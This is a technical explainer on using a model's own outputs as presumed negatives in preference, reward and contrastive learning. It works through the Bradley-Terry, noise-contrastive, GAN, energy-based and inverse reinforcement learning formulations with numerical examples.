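# Treating model-generated samples as negatives in preference and reward learning

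## The assumption that a model's own output is the worse one

Preference learning methods train an AI system on pairs of outputs, where one output in each pair is treated as better than the other. Developers use them mostly to turn raw language models into assistants. A common shortcut is to pair an answer from a person, an expert or a stronger model with an answer to the same prompt from the model being trained, and to label the latter as worse without comparing the two. Older methods for generating images and for imitating human game players use much the same shortcut.

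*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical pair. The prompt asks which form of transportation is most popular with commuters in Southampton, England. The reference answer begins with a disclaimer that it has no access to current data, then names buses and adds that the city has a good network of trains and taxis. The model's answer gives figures of 55% for cars, 23% for public transportation, 12% for bikes and 10% for walking. The reference answer is labeled "chosen" and the model's answer is labeled "rejected".

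Chen and colleagues remark that the model may have hallucinated the percentages. That's a fair complaint, but it didn't affect the labeling, since any other answer from the model would have received the same label. The rejected answer may be the better one on the question asked, because in most English cities outside London more people drive to work than take the bus. The chosen answer is also model-generated, although the paper describes such answers as human. It comes from UltraChat, a corpus of about 1.4 million dialogues that its makers produced with OpenAI's Turbo models.

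### Why people skip the comparison

Researchers assume the model's output is worse mostly because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large annotation effort in which each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, and the work took roughly nine months. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 pairs in their first round of training. At the Skywork team's rates, human judgments on that many pairs would have cost $5,000 to $35,000 and taken four to six months.

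Each judgment also carries very little information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an hour of a person's time yields a few hundred bits. Some of the paper's runs added automatic pairs in which a human player's clip was labelled better than the agent's. A team that already has good answers can use them as the preferred half of each pair, and needs only computing time to generate the other half.

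### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. A language model generates an answer y to a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability, π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Sampling* means drawing an answer according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

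A *demonstration*, or for language models a *reference answer*, is an output that training treats as good. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the expert who produces it is typically a person but sometimes a large, well-aligned model such as GPT-4. The simplest way to use demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the policy to make them more probable. Its loss is −log π(y|x), averaged over the demonstrations. The loss on a reference answer is 1.61 when the policy gives it a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 when the probability is 0.5. The average loss is lowest when the policy produces answers in the same proportions as they appear in the demonstrations.

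This loss doesn't mark any answer as bad, and other answers lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one. That is a second reason to use negatives, meaning outputs that a loss scores down or ranks below another. With them, the policy can learn more from demonstrations it has already been trained on. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two more passes of supervised fine-tuning over the same data improved the average benchmark score by no more than 1%.

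Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a language model on judgments about which answers are better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a function r(x, y) that scores an answer y to a prompt x. Finally, the language model (the policy) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

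The quantity to maximize in that last step is usually

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, often the result of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts away. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases a proxy hard enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons.

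For a fixed reward the best policy has a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues take over from the theory of choice:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The same exponential applies to errors in the reward, so a slightly higher reward for the wrong answer can make the policy produce it almost every time.

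### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, nearly everyone uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the larger the gap between rewards, the more predictable the winner. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a slightly unreliable judge, who perceives each option's reward plus random noise and picks whichever looks larger. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the sigmoid.

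Training then minimizes the logistic loss

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a reward model gives r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, it predicts that a beats b with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the data record a as the winner and 1.31 if they record b. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded winner, so it is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model and 0.73 when the label contradicts it. If a is the better answer, a wrong label therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large as a right one.

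The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 have the same effect as 2 and 1. Training settles on a gap that reflects how often each answer wins. If judges see the same two answers many times and choose a in 73% of cases, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. If a wins every time, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and the scores keep moving apart until something else stops the training.

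### Three claims in one label

The Bradley-Terry loss works the same way wherever the label came from. Whether r ends up measuring quality depends on what the label "rejected" meant when somebody attached it, and it can carry three different claims:

- the source claim: this answer came from the model;
- the frequency claim: the model produces this answer more often than the demonstrations do;
- the quality claim: this answer is worse than the one it is paired with.

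When the losing response always comes from the model, the claim that it is model-generated is true by construction, but it provides little information about the response because a demonstrator could have written the same words. One sample prompt in Zeng and colleagues is a question about the capital of the United States, with "Washington, DC" as the expert's response. A decent model will often give the same answer. The two responses in the pair are then identical, so the reward gap is zero whatever the reward model's parameters are, and the pair contributes nothing to training.

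Now suppose demonstrators write "Washington, DC" nine times in ten and plain "Washington" otherwise, while the model uses the two forms equally often. Among the pairs whose two sides differ, "Washington, DC" wins nine times in ten, and the Bradley-Terry loss settles on a gap of 2.2 in its favor. Nobody would say that one answer is that much better than the other. The reward model has picked up a habit of the demonstrators, and it has done so correctly, because relative frequency is all that these labels contain. (The general form of this is a density ratio: the probability of an answer under the demonstrations divided by its probability under the source of the negatives.)

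A preference model is supposed to express which answer is better. Labeling a language model's own output as the worse answer therefore assumes that whatever the demonstrators do more often than the model also makes an answer good. This is sometimes quite safe to assume, as when the model writes broken sentences and the demonstrators don't. Chen and colleagues justify their labels by reporting a "persistent quality gap" between the reference answers and the model's, which they illustrate with the Southampton pair.

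In that pair, the source claim holds, and the frequency claim probably does too, if precise but unsupported percentages are rarer in the references than in the model's output. The quality claim holds for the percentages but may well fail for the choice of cars over buses. A loss on whole answers cannot separate the two, so it penalizes the choice of cars along with the invented figures.

The assumption also becomes less accurate as training succeeds. Chen and colleagues aim for a policy whose answers are indistinguishable from the reference answers. When a policy gets close to that point, training still treats its answer as the worse one in every pair, although the two are about equally good.

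### Presumed and judged negatives

A *presumed negative* is labeled negative only because a model generated it, while a *judged negative* lost a comparison made by a person, a reward model or a program that checks answers. In ordinary preference learning, the label usually can't be inferred from the source, because both answers are model samples. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators compared two model outputs for the image-understanding part of Llama 3, marked one as chosen and the other as rejected, and rated the comparison on a seven-point scale.

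A judge can also decline to pick a loser. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, annotators compared two clips of play, each under two seconds long, and could call them equally good or say that no comparison was possible. The team counted a tie as half a win for each clip in the training data and discarded the incomparable pairs. When the label is presumed, every pair gets a winner, even if the two answers differ only by a comma.

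The judge can be a reward model instead of a human or, where questions have known answers, a simple correctness check. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of how to build preference pairs, describes a recipe, popular by 2025, that draws several answers from the policy, often five, scores them all with an existing reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. It also reports that drawing more samples per prompt did not make the trained models any better. In a comparison run for *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the correct answer served as chosen, and the rejected answer was the most frequent incorrect one among 16 samples from the model. As in pairs that presume the model's output is worse, a reference answer is chosen and a model sample is rejected, but here the check prevents a correct sample from being rejected.

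Language models can now judge pairs so cheaply that cost is much less of a reason to assume, without checking, that a model's own output is the worse one. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example and annotation by a language model at $0.001 to $0.01, so a model could judge 50,000 pairs for $50 to $500. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar budgets and found that synthetic data reached high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and on summarization it did not catch up at any budget they tried. Because they compared synthetic pairs with human ones, their result doesn't show that judging can safely be skipped. They also found that human annotation doesn't guarantee good data, since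 one widely used source of human preferences did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the domain.

Some negatives fall between the two types. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes having a language model insert errors into reference answers and using the damaged copies as rejected answers. Nobody compares the answers in these pairs, but the inserted errors are a specific reason to believe the rejected one is worse. Meta also reused answers left over from rejection sampling, which draws many answers and keeps the best ones. These leftover answers ranked below others but may still have been good. In a judged pair, the rejected answer is the worse of the two, but it isn't necessarily bad.

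*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports that an expert wrote the accepted answer in 91.0% of 5,386 annotated pairs. A model wrote the accepted answer in the other 487 pairs, so presuming that the model's output was worse would have reversed those labels. The 91% is not a general estimate, because it depends on how much care those experts took and which models their answers were compared with.

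The data-tools company Argilla tested this assumption more directly on orca_dpo_pairs, a popular public dataset. According to Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, the original dataset "just assumes" that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is always the better one. Argilla shuffled the two answers in each of the 12,859 pairs and asked GPT-4-turbo to rate both. The judge rated the chosen answer higher in only a little over half of the pairs. In about 2,000 pairs, it rated the rejected answer higher. If the judge was right, these rejected answers were *false negatives*, meaning good outputs labeled as negatives, or were at least better than the answers chosen over them. About 4,000 more pairs were counted as ties, including any for which the judge returned no rating.

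GPT-4-turbo can make mistakes as a judge, and it was rating answers from its own family of models. If it favored those answers, it would have tended to confirm the original labels, so the true number of reversals could be higher. Argilla then kept 5,922 pairs and trained a better model on them than on the full set. But the filter had also removed pairs whose winning answer scored below 8 and questions that appear in a well-known set of math problems, so the improvement can't be attributed to the corrected labels alone.

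## What a classifier learns from data and model samples

Training on presumed negatives teaches a classifier to predict whether an answer came from the data or the model, however developers plan to use its scores. The ideal classifier has an exact formula that depends only on how often each source produces a given answer. Several older methods for modeling images, speech and text are based on the same formula, and what people learned from them about negatives also applies here.

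### The optimal classifier

Fix one prompt. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the demonstrations and q(y) its probability under the model. A classifier D sees equal numbers of answers from both sources and estimates the probability that each one is a demonstration. Its loss is −log D(y) when y is a demonstration and −log(1 − D(y)) when y is a model sample, so the expected contribution of answer y is

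−p(y) log D(y) − q(y) log(1 − D(y))

The slope with respect to D(y) is zero when p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1 − D(y)), which gives

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues prove the result in much this way in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A classifier usually computes an unbounded number, the *logit*, and then turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function. The logit for the optimal D is log(D/(1 − D)), which simplifies to log(p(y)/q(y)), the logarithm of the density ratio. Methods that use a classifier as a reward often use this logit.

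A small example shows what such a reward measures. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A names Canberra in one plain sentence, as the demonstrators usually do. Answer B also names Canberra, but in the model's style, with a cheerful opening and a bulleted list. Answer C wrongly names Sydney. The demonstrators write C one time in twenty.

| | A: correct, demonstrators' style | B: correct, model's style | C: wrong |
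|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, p | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model samples, q | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Classifier output, p/(p+q) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Reward, log(p/q) | 1.39 | −1.20 | −1.79 |

Counting gives the same outputs as the formula. Among 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 model samples, answer B appears 150 times as a demonstration and 500 times as a model sample. The classifier's best estimate of the probability that B is a demonstration is therefore 150/650, or about 23%.

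The rewards rank the three answers sensibly, but the gaps between them are strange. The reward falls by 2.59 from A to B, which differ only in style, and by only 0.59 from B to C, where a wrong answer replaces a correct one. This happens because the demonstrators and the model differ more in how they write than in how often they are right.

Making the model more accurate can also cause the reward to rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the developers remove two-thirds of the model's errors without changing its style, so that q becomes (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The reward for A stays at 1.39, B falls to −1.54 and C rises to −0.69. C, the wrong answer, now outranks B, the correct answer in the model's style, by 0.85. This happens because the reward is lower the more the model overproduces an answer relative to the demonstrators, and the model produces C twice as often as they do but B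 almost five times as often.

Unequal sample sizes don't change any of these gaps. With ν model samples for every demonstration, the optimal logit is log(p/q) − log ν, so every score shifts by the same amount. The classifier's limits are a bigger departure from the theory, because the formula holds for a classifier that has unlimited data and can give each answer its own value. A neural network shares its parameters across answers and rarely trains on the same long answer twice, so it has to estimate the ratio from features that recur.

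### Pairs give the same ratio

The Bradley-Terry loss compares answers in pairs, but it leads to the same ratio. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a setting where the demonstrations come from a stronger language model.

Their proof works with one pair of answers at a time. If we draw 1,000 pairs in the running example (with the original q), each made of one demonstration and one model sample, then on average A is chosen and B rejected in 0.80 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 400 of them. B is chosen and A rejected in 0.15 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 30. The loss on these 430 pairs is lowest when the reward gap equals the log of the odds, log(400/30) = 2.59. For B and C, the counts are 45 and 25, so the best gap is log(45/25) = 0.59. For A and C, the counts are 240 and 10, so the best gap is log(240/10) = 3.18. The remaining 250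 pairs contain the same answer twice.

These gaps are consistent, since 2.59 + 0.59 = 3.18, so one set of scores can satisfy all three at once. In general, the best gap between answers a and b is

log(p(a)q(b) / (p(b)q(a))) = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))

and the scores that achieve it are r(x, y) = log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) + c(x). Ma and colleagues assume that both sources give every answer some probability, which ensures that these gaps are finite and that no others do equally well.

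The constant c(x) can be any number and can differ between prompts, so a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't mean that the first answer is better, or even that it looks more like a demonstration. A classifier that scores single answers has no such arbitrary constant, because it has to output an actual probability. The constant doesn't affect a policy update that compares only answers to the same prompt.

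Pairing every negative with a demonstration for the same prompt controls for the prompt, so the reward model can't score an answer highly just because its topic is common among the demonstrations. Among answers to a single prompt, it learns the same density ratio as the plain classifier, so it is still classifying sources rather than judging quality.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used this ratio to fit statistical models, not to judge quality. These models give each possible output a positive weight, but the weights don't automatically sum to one. An output's probability is its weight divided by Z, the sum of the weights of all possible outputs, which no computer can calculate for images.

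Noise-contrastive estimation treats the normalizing constant Z as one more parameter to learn. Maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as the model allows, can't do this because shrinking Z raises the probability of everything without limit. Noise-contrastive estimation instead draws noise samples from a known distribution q and trains a classifier to tell them from the data. The classifier uses the model's density p to compute the probability that a sample is data, p/(p + q). If Z is too small, p is too large, so the classifier misclassifies noise as data and the loss goes up.

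In the running example, suppose a model gives A, B and C weights of 16, 3 and 1, which are in the right proportions. The classifier's outputs match the optimal ones only if Z = 20, which turns the weights into probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012) proves that with unlimited data the method recovers p in general. The method does not require the probabilities to sum to one, but they do at the optimum.

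The proof requires noise wherever there is data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example of data that are all positive numbers and noise that is all negative. The classifier can't learn how the data are distributed because there is no noise among the positive numbers to compare them with. Similarly, when a language model never produces an answer that the demonstrators give, the ratio for that answer is infinite.

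Even when the noise covers the data, a classifier learns very little if the two are too different. Suppose the negatives in the running example were random strings of words that matched each of the three answers once in 10,000 draws. The optimal outputs for A, B and C would be 0.9999, 0.9993 and 0.998. A classifier could recognize English, give all three answers the same output, and have a loss only about 0.0002 higher than the optimum. With the model's own samples as negatives, a classifier that ignored the differences among the three answers would have a loss about 0.39 higher than the optimum.

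A good technical reason to use the model's own samples as negatives is that they force the classifier to rely on finer differences than random words would. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data in some respect, and as many noise samples as the computer can handle. When the noise matches the data exactly and the model's probabilities already sum to one, they calculate that the mean squared estimation error is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. With enough noise samples, the error no longer depends on the choice of noise.

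*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) proves that the negatives that minimize the estimation error generally come from a different distribution than the data. The best share of noise is also generally not 50%. A follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), still describes noise that imitates the data as likely to be optimal or close to it in practice. In both papers, "optimal" refers to how accurately the method estimates p, so neither result shows whether the negatives are worse than the data.

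### Many negatives at once

A classifier can also pick the one demonstration out of a larger set. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a popular loss for this, called InfoNCE. Given one positive and N − 1 negatives, the loss is

−log(exp(r(positive)) / sum of exp(r) over all N candidates)

With N = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose one of three candidates, A, B and C, is a demonstration and the model generated the other two. If their density ratios are 4, 0.3 and 0.17, the probability that A is the demonstration is 4/4.47, or about 90%, compared with 7% for B and 4% for C. The scores that produce these probabilities are again log(p/q) plus a constant, and van den Oord and colleagues show that this holds for any number of negatives. More negatives can make training more efficient, but the scores still measure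 relative frequency rather than quality.

Van den Oord and colleagues didn't think of their negatives as bad either. In their speech experiments, a network was given a stretch of recorded speech and had to pick out what came a fraction of a second later. The negatives were other stretches of real speech from the same pool of 251 readers. They wanted the network to learn a useful internal representation of sound, which they tested by training a simple classifier on it to recognize 41 speech sounds.

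The source of the negatives affected what the network learned. Accuracy on speech sounds was 57.3% when the team took negatives from a mixture of speakers but never from the current recording, and 64.6% when they took them from other recordings by the same speaker. With mixed speakers, the network could probably rule out many negatives by voice without learning much about the sounds, which wouldn't work when every sample had the same voice. A reward model trained on presumed negatives could similarly rely on style whenever the generating model's style is recognizably different from the demonstrators'.

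*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) fits the single-answer classifier, the pairwise loss and InfoNCE into one family. They differ in whether the classifier can also answer "none of these". Without that option, the scores estimate the density ratio only up to a constant for each context. If some sets contain only negatives and the classifier has to recognize them, the scores estimate the ratio itself. Ryu and colleagues found that adding the option gave much better estimates of how strongly two variables depend on each other, but did not improve the representations on later tasks.

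### Generative adversarial networks

In noise-contrastive estimation, the noise distribution stays fixed while the classifier learns. Goodfellow and colleagues also train the source of negatives. Their *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The generator is the policy in this setting. Training alternates between improving the discriminator on fresh samples and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

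*f-GAN* (2016) describes noise-contrastive estimation as the special case of GAN training in which the generator never changes. After noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier contains the model of the data, whereas GAN users keep the generator and often discard the discriminator.

One practical reason to update the generator during training is that it supplies harder negatives as it improves. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with fixed noise, learning slows dramatically once the model is even roughly right about a small subset of the variables. By then the noise is easy to spot, and the classifier has the same problem as with random strings of words.

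The generator's improvement depends on the discriminator's formula. In the running example, the best discriminator labels A a demonstration and B and C model samples, and it is right 80% of the time. As the generator's distribution q shifts toward the data distribution p, this accuracy falls toward 50%. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that with an optimal discriminator, the generator's objective equals −log 4 plus twice the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between p and q, which is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their equal mixture. It is zero only when p = q, so the ideal generator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

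Early in training, though, a discriminator can be too accurate to help the generator improve. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes a case where the optimal discriminator outputs exactly 1 on all data and 0 on all generated samples, so its outputs don't show which samples are closer to being right. Goodfellow and colleagues met a milder version of this problem and had the generator maximize log D instead of minimizing log(1 − D). If the discriminator gives a sample a probability of 0.001, the slope with respect to the logit is 0.001 under the original objective and 0.999 under the new one. Both objectives have the same solution, p = q.

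### Negatives that stand in for a sum

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood can use model samples as negatives, even though the goal is not to penalize the model's output. An *energy-based* model gives each answer y a score s(y), which is the energy with its sign reversed, and a probability exp(s(y))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all answers. The log-probability of a demonstration y is s(y) − log Z, so training can increase it by raising s(y) or lowering Z.

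Lowering Z means lowering the scores of all answers, and an answer matters to Z in proportion to its current probability. The gradient of the average log-likelihood therefore has two parts:

average of ∂s(y) over the data − average of ∂s(y) over the model's own samples

where ∂s(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's parameters. The data term raises the scores of demonstrations. The model term lowers the scores of whatever the model generates, and it is there only because the probabilities have to sum to one.

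If each answer in the running example has its own adjustable score, the gradient for that score is p(y) − q(y), which is +0.60 for A, −0.35 for B and −0.25 for C. The correct answer B is pushed down more than the wrong answer C because the model overproduces it by more. A is also pushed down each time the model generates it, but the demonstrations push it up four times as often. If the model produced C exactly 5% of the time, the two pushes on C would cancel and training would not correct the error. *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* (2022) explains that points that are likely in the data receive both pushes and stay probable, so only points that are unlikely in the data lose probability overall.

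For these three answers, this is exactly the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. A language model can compute the effect of normalization directly, one token at a time, without sampling. Other models can only estimate this effect by sampling, which can be very slow.

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) trains models that multiply many simple distributions together. Hinton called their samples "fantasy data". Generating them properly takes a long chain of small random changes, and the samples come from all over the model's distribution, so their high variance obscures the gradient. Hinton's shortcut, *contrastive divergence*, starts the chain at a real data point and runs it for one step. In that step, the model infers hidden variables from the data point and generates a reconstruction from them. Training then raises the score of the original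 and lowers the score of the reconstruction.

Each negative is then a slightly altered copy of a positive. Hinton compared this to the matched pairs in a clinical trial, where most of the irrelevant variation cancels. The update leaves out one term of the exact gradient, which his simulations suggested was small enough to ignore. The update also doesn't prevent the model from assigning high probability to regions far from any data, because no reconstructions fall there. Hinton thought this unlikely for smooth models and noted that longer chains could find such regions.

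In one demonstration, the data formed clusters on a grid with one position empty, and the trained model generated points at that position too. The absence of those points from the data doesn't settle whether they are errors or successes, because that depends on whether someone wants the model to copy the data exactly or to discover the grid.

### Noise copied from the model

A policy that supplies its own negatives can also serve as its own classifier. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) analyzes this case as *self-contrastive estimation*, a variant of noise-contrastive estimation in which a new frozen copy of the model becomes the noise distribution before every training step. The classifier computes π/(π + q), where π is the trainable model and q is the copy.

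At the moment of copying, π and q are equal, so the classifier outputs 1/2 for every answer and cannot distinguish demonstrations from negatives. It still has a gradient, because training can change π but not q. A demonstration y contributes half the gradient of log π(y), which is half of an ordinary maximum-likelihood step, while a negative y contributes minus half the gradient of log π(y). The negatives have no net effect on average, because they are samples from π at this point and the average gradient of log π over samples from π is always zero, since the probabilities sum to one before and after any change.

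So the expected update is half a step of maximum likelihood, and the negatives add nothing to it. In the running example, the score gradients are +0.30, −0.175 and −0.125, half of those for supervised fine-tuning. The classifier's objective also stays at −2 log 2, because every step starts with a new copy that is indistinguishable from the model.

This result is a problem for the idea that a model learns from its own mistakes by treating its samples as bad. Under this loss, with a fresh copy of the model at every step, all the information comes from the demonstrations. But this holds only on average. A finite batch of negatives still moves the model randomly, and *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* notes that the variance can exceed that of maximum likelihood. If the copy is out of date, the cancellation is no longer exact.

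A GAN generator doesn't follow the maximum-likelihood gradient, even with a perfect discriminator. Goodfellow shows that to do so, it would need p/q as its reward, which is 4, 0.3 and 0.17 in the running example. This ratio is the exponential of the discriminator's logit, so it is available. But an untrained generator almost never produces samples with a high ratio, so the gradient estimate would depend on a few rare samples, and Goodfellow considers its variance too high for practical use.

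### Right for imitation, wrong as a ranking

The logarithm of the ratio is a much tamer reward, and combined with a KL penalty it also leads exactly to the demonstrations. The best policy is then proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Let the starting model π₀ be the same q that supplied the negatives, set the penalty weight β to 1, and use r = log(p/q). The result is

q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = p(y)

The first version of the running example gives 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 for A, 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 for B and 0.30 × 0.167 = 0.05 for C. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the free constant in a pairwise reward. The second version, in which the wrong answer, C, outranks B, gives the same final probabilities. C has a higher reward than B but still ends up less likely, because it starts at 10% and falls to 5%, while B starts at 70% and falls to 15%.

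The reward therefore correctly specifies how much to raise or lower the probability of each answer, from its current level, to turn this particular model into a copy of the demonstrators. But it can mislead when used to judge which answers are good. For example, a developer who used the second version's reward to choose the better of samples B and C would pick Sydney.

The same reward also works badly with a different starting model. If a model produces A, B and C equally often, the update with β = 1 moves it to about 85%, 5% and 11%. It then gives C, the wrong answer, more than twice as often as B, although the demonstrators write B three times as often as C. Changing β is less harmful here. With β = 0.5 and the original q, the policy gives A about 98% of the time, far more often than the demonstrators do, and is almost never wrong. But it avoids errors only because the answer with the highest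 ratio happens to be correct.

If the discriminator keeps adapting and the policy reaches p, then p/q = 1 for every answer, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and every reward is zero. The policy still answers "Sydney" one time in twenty, and that answer gets the same reward as "Canberra". *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this has to happen in an ordinary GAN. Only the discriminator's score moves the generator, so if the score still favored some answers over others, the generator would shift toward them and away from the data. It can stay at p only when every answer gets the same score. A discriminator saved at the end of successful training is therefore the least useful one for ranking answers.

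Dai and colleagues avoid this by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for spreading probability over many outputs. At the optimum, the bonus exactly balances the discriminator's preference for common answers, so the discriminator can keep a score equal to log p plus a constant. The discriminator loss must also change, because adding the bonus to the original GAN doesn't produce both a correct generator and an informative discriminator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, obtain log p differently. When the generator's probabilities are known, as they are for a language model, the classifier can subtract log q from its input and learn only the part that describes the data. They show that this makes a GAN equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning,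 which infers a reward from demonstrated behavior.

With log p as the reward, the scores in the running example are −0.22 for A, −1.90 for B and −3.00 for C. These scores don't depend on the model, so C no longer overtakes B when the model improves. The penalty for style (1.67, from A to B) is still larger than the penalty for a wrong answer (1.10, from B to C). C comes last only because the demonstrators seldom make that mistake. If they wrote "Sydney" more often than they used the model's cheerful format, log p would also rank C above B.

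## Rewards learned by separating demonstrations from an agent's behavior

Robots and game-playing programs make many choices in a row, and each choice affects which situations they face next. Their output is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states (such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints) and the actions taken in them. The simplest way to learn from an expert's trajectories is *behavioral cloning*, the counterpart of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state. A known weakness is that one small mistake puts the agent in a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes larger mistakes. The methods below let the agent act during training and use its trajectories as negatives.

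### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has to choose among many rewards that fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the choice by assuming that the expert chooses better trajectories exponentially more often. When actions have predictable effects, the probability of a trajectory τ is

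p(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards r(s, a) for each state and action along the way and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Slightly worse trajectories are only slightly less likely, so the model tolerates an imperfect expert. Ziebart and colleagues wanted this tolerance because they were modeling the routes of real drivers.

Fitting r means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. This is an energy-based model with R as the score, so the gradient has the same two parts as before:

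average of ∂R over the demonstrations − average of ∂R over trajectories drawn from p

The trajectories in the second average come from an agent that has fully adapted to the current reward plus a bonus for randomness. Training therefore raises the reward for the expert's behavior and lowers it for the agent's.

Because R is a sum over steps, the push on each step's reward equals how often the expert takes that step minus how often the agent does. If expert drivers cross a bridge on 90% of their trips and the agent crosses it on 60%, the push on the bridge's reward is +0.30. A road that both use on every trip gets no push, even if the trip requires it.

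The second average takes the most computation because the agent has to adapt again after every change to the reward. Early methods computed Z exactly, which is practical only when there are few states and the rules for moving between them are known.

### The equivalence with GANs

The guided cost learning algorithm estimates Z by averaging exp(R)/q over trajectories sampled from a policy q. Dividing by q corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory. In the capital-of-Australia example, let exp(R) be 16, 3 and 1 for answers A, B and C, so that Z is 20. With the model's original probabilities, each sample of A contributes 16/0.20 = 80 to the average, each B contributes 6 and each C about 3. The average is 20, but most of it comes from A, which is only one sample in five. Mixing in an equal number of demonstrations makes the contributions more even, at 32, 9 and 6. The algorithm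 also keeps training q to earn a high reward while staying as random as possible. If q reaches p, every sample contributes exactly 20.

This is the form of inverse reinforcement learning that Finn and colleagues prove equivalent to a GAN. The discriminator is

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Since q(τ) is known, the discriminator learns only R and Z. The proof has three steps. First, the value of Z that minimizes the classification loss is the same weighted average that guided cost learning uses. Second, at that value, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the reward's parameters equals the gradient of the inverse reinforcement learning objective. Third, if the policy's reward is the discriminator's logit, log D − log(1 − D), that reward simplifies to R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Its average over the policy's samples is the expected value of R(τ) plus the policy's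 entropy, minus the constant log Z. The sampling policy was already maximizing this objective.

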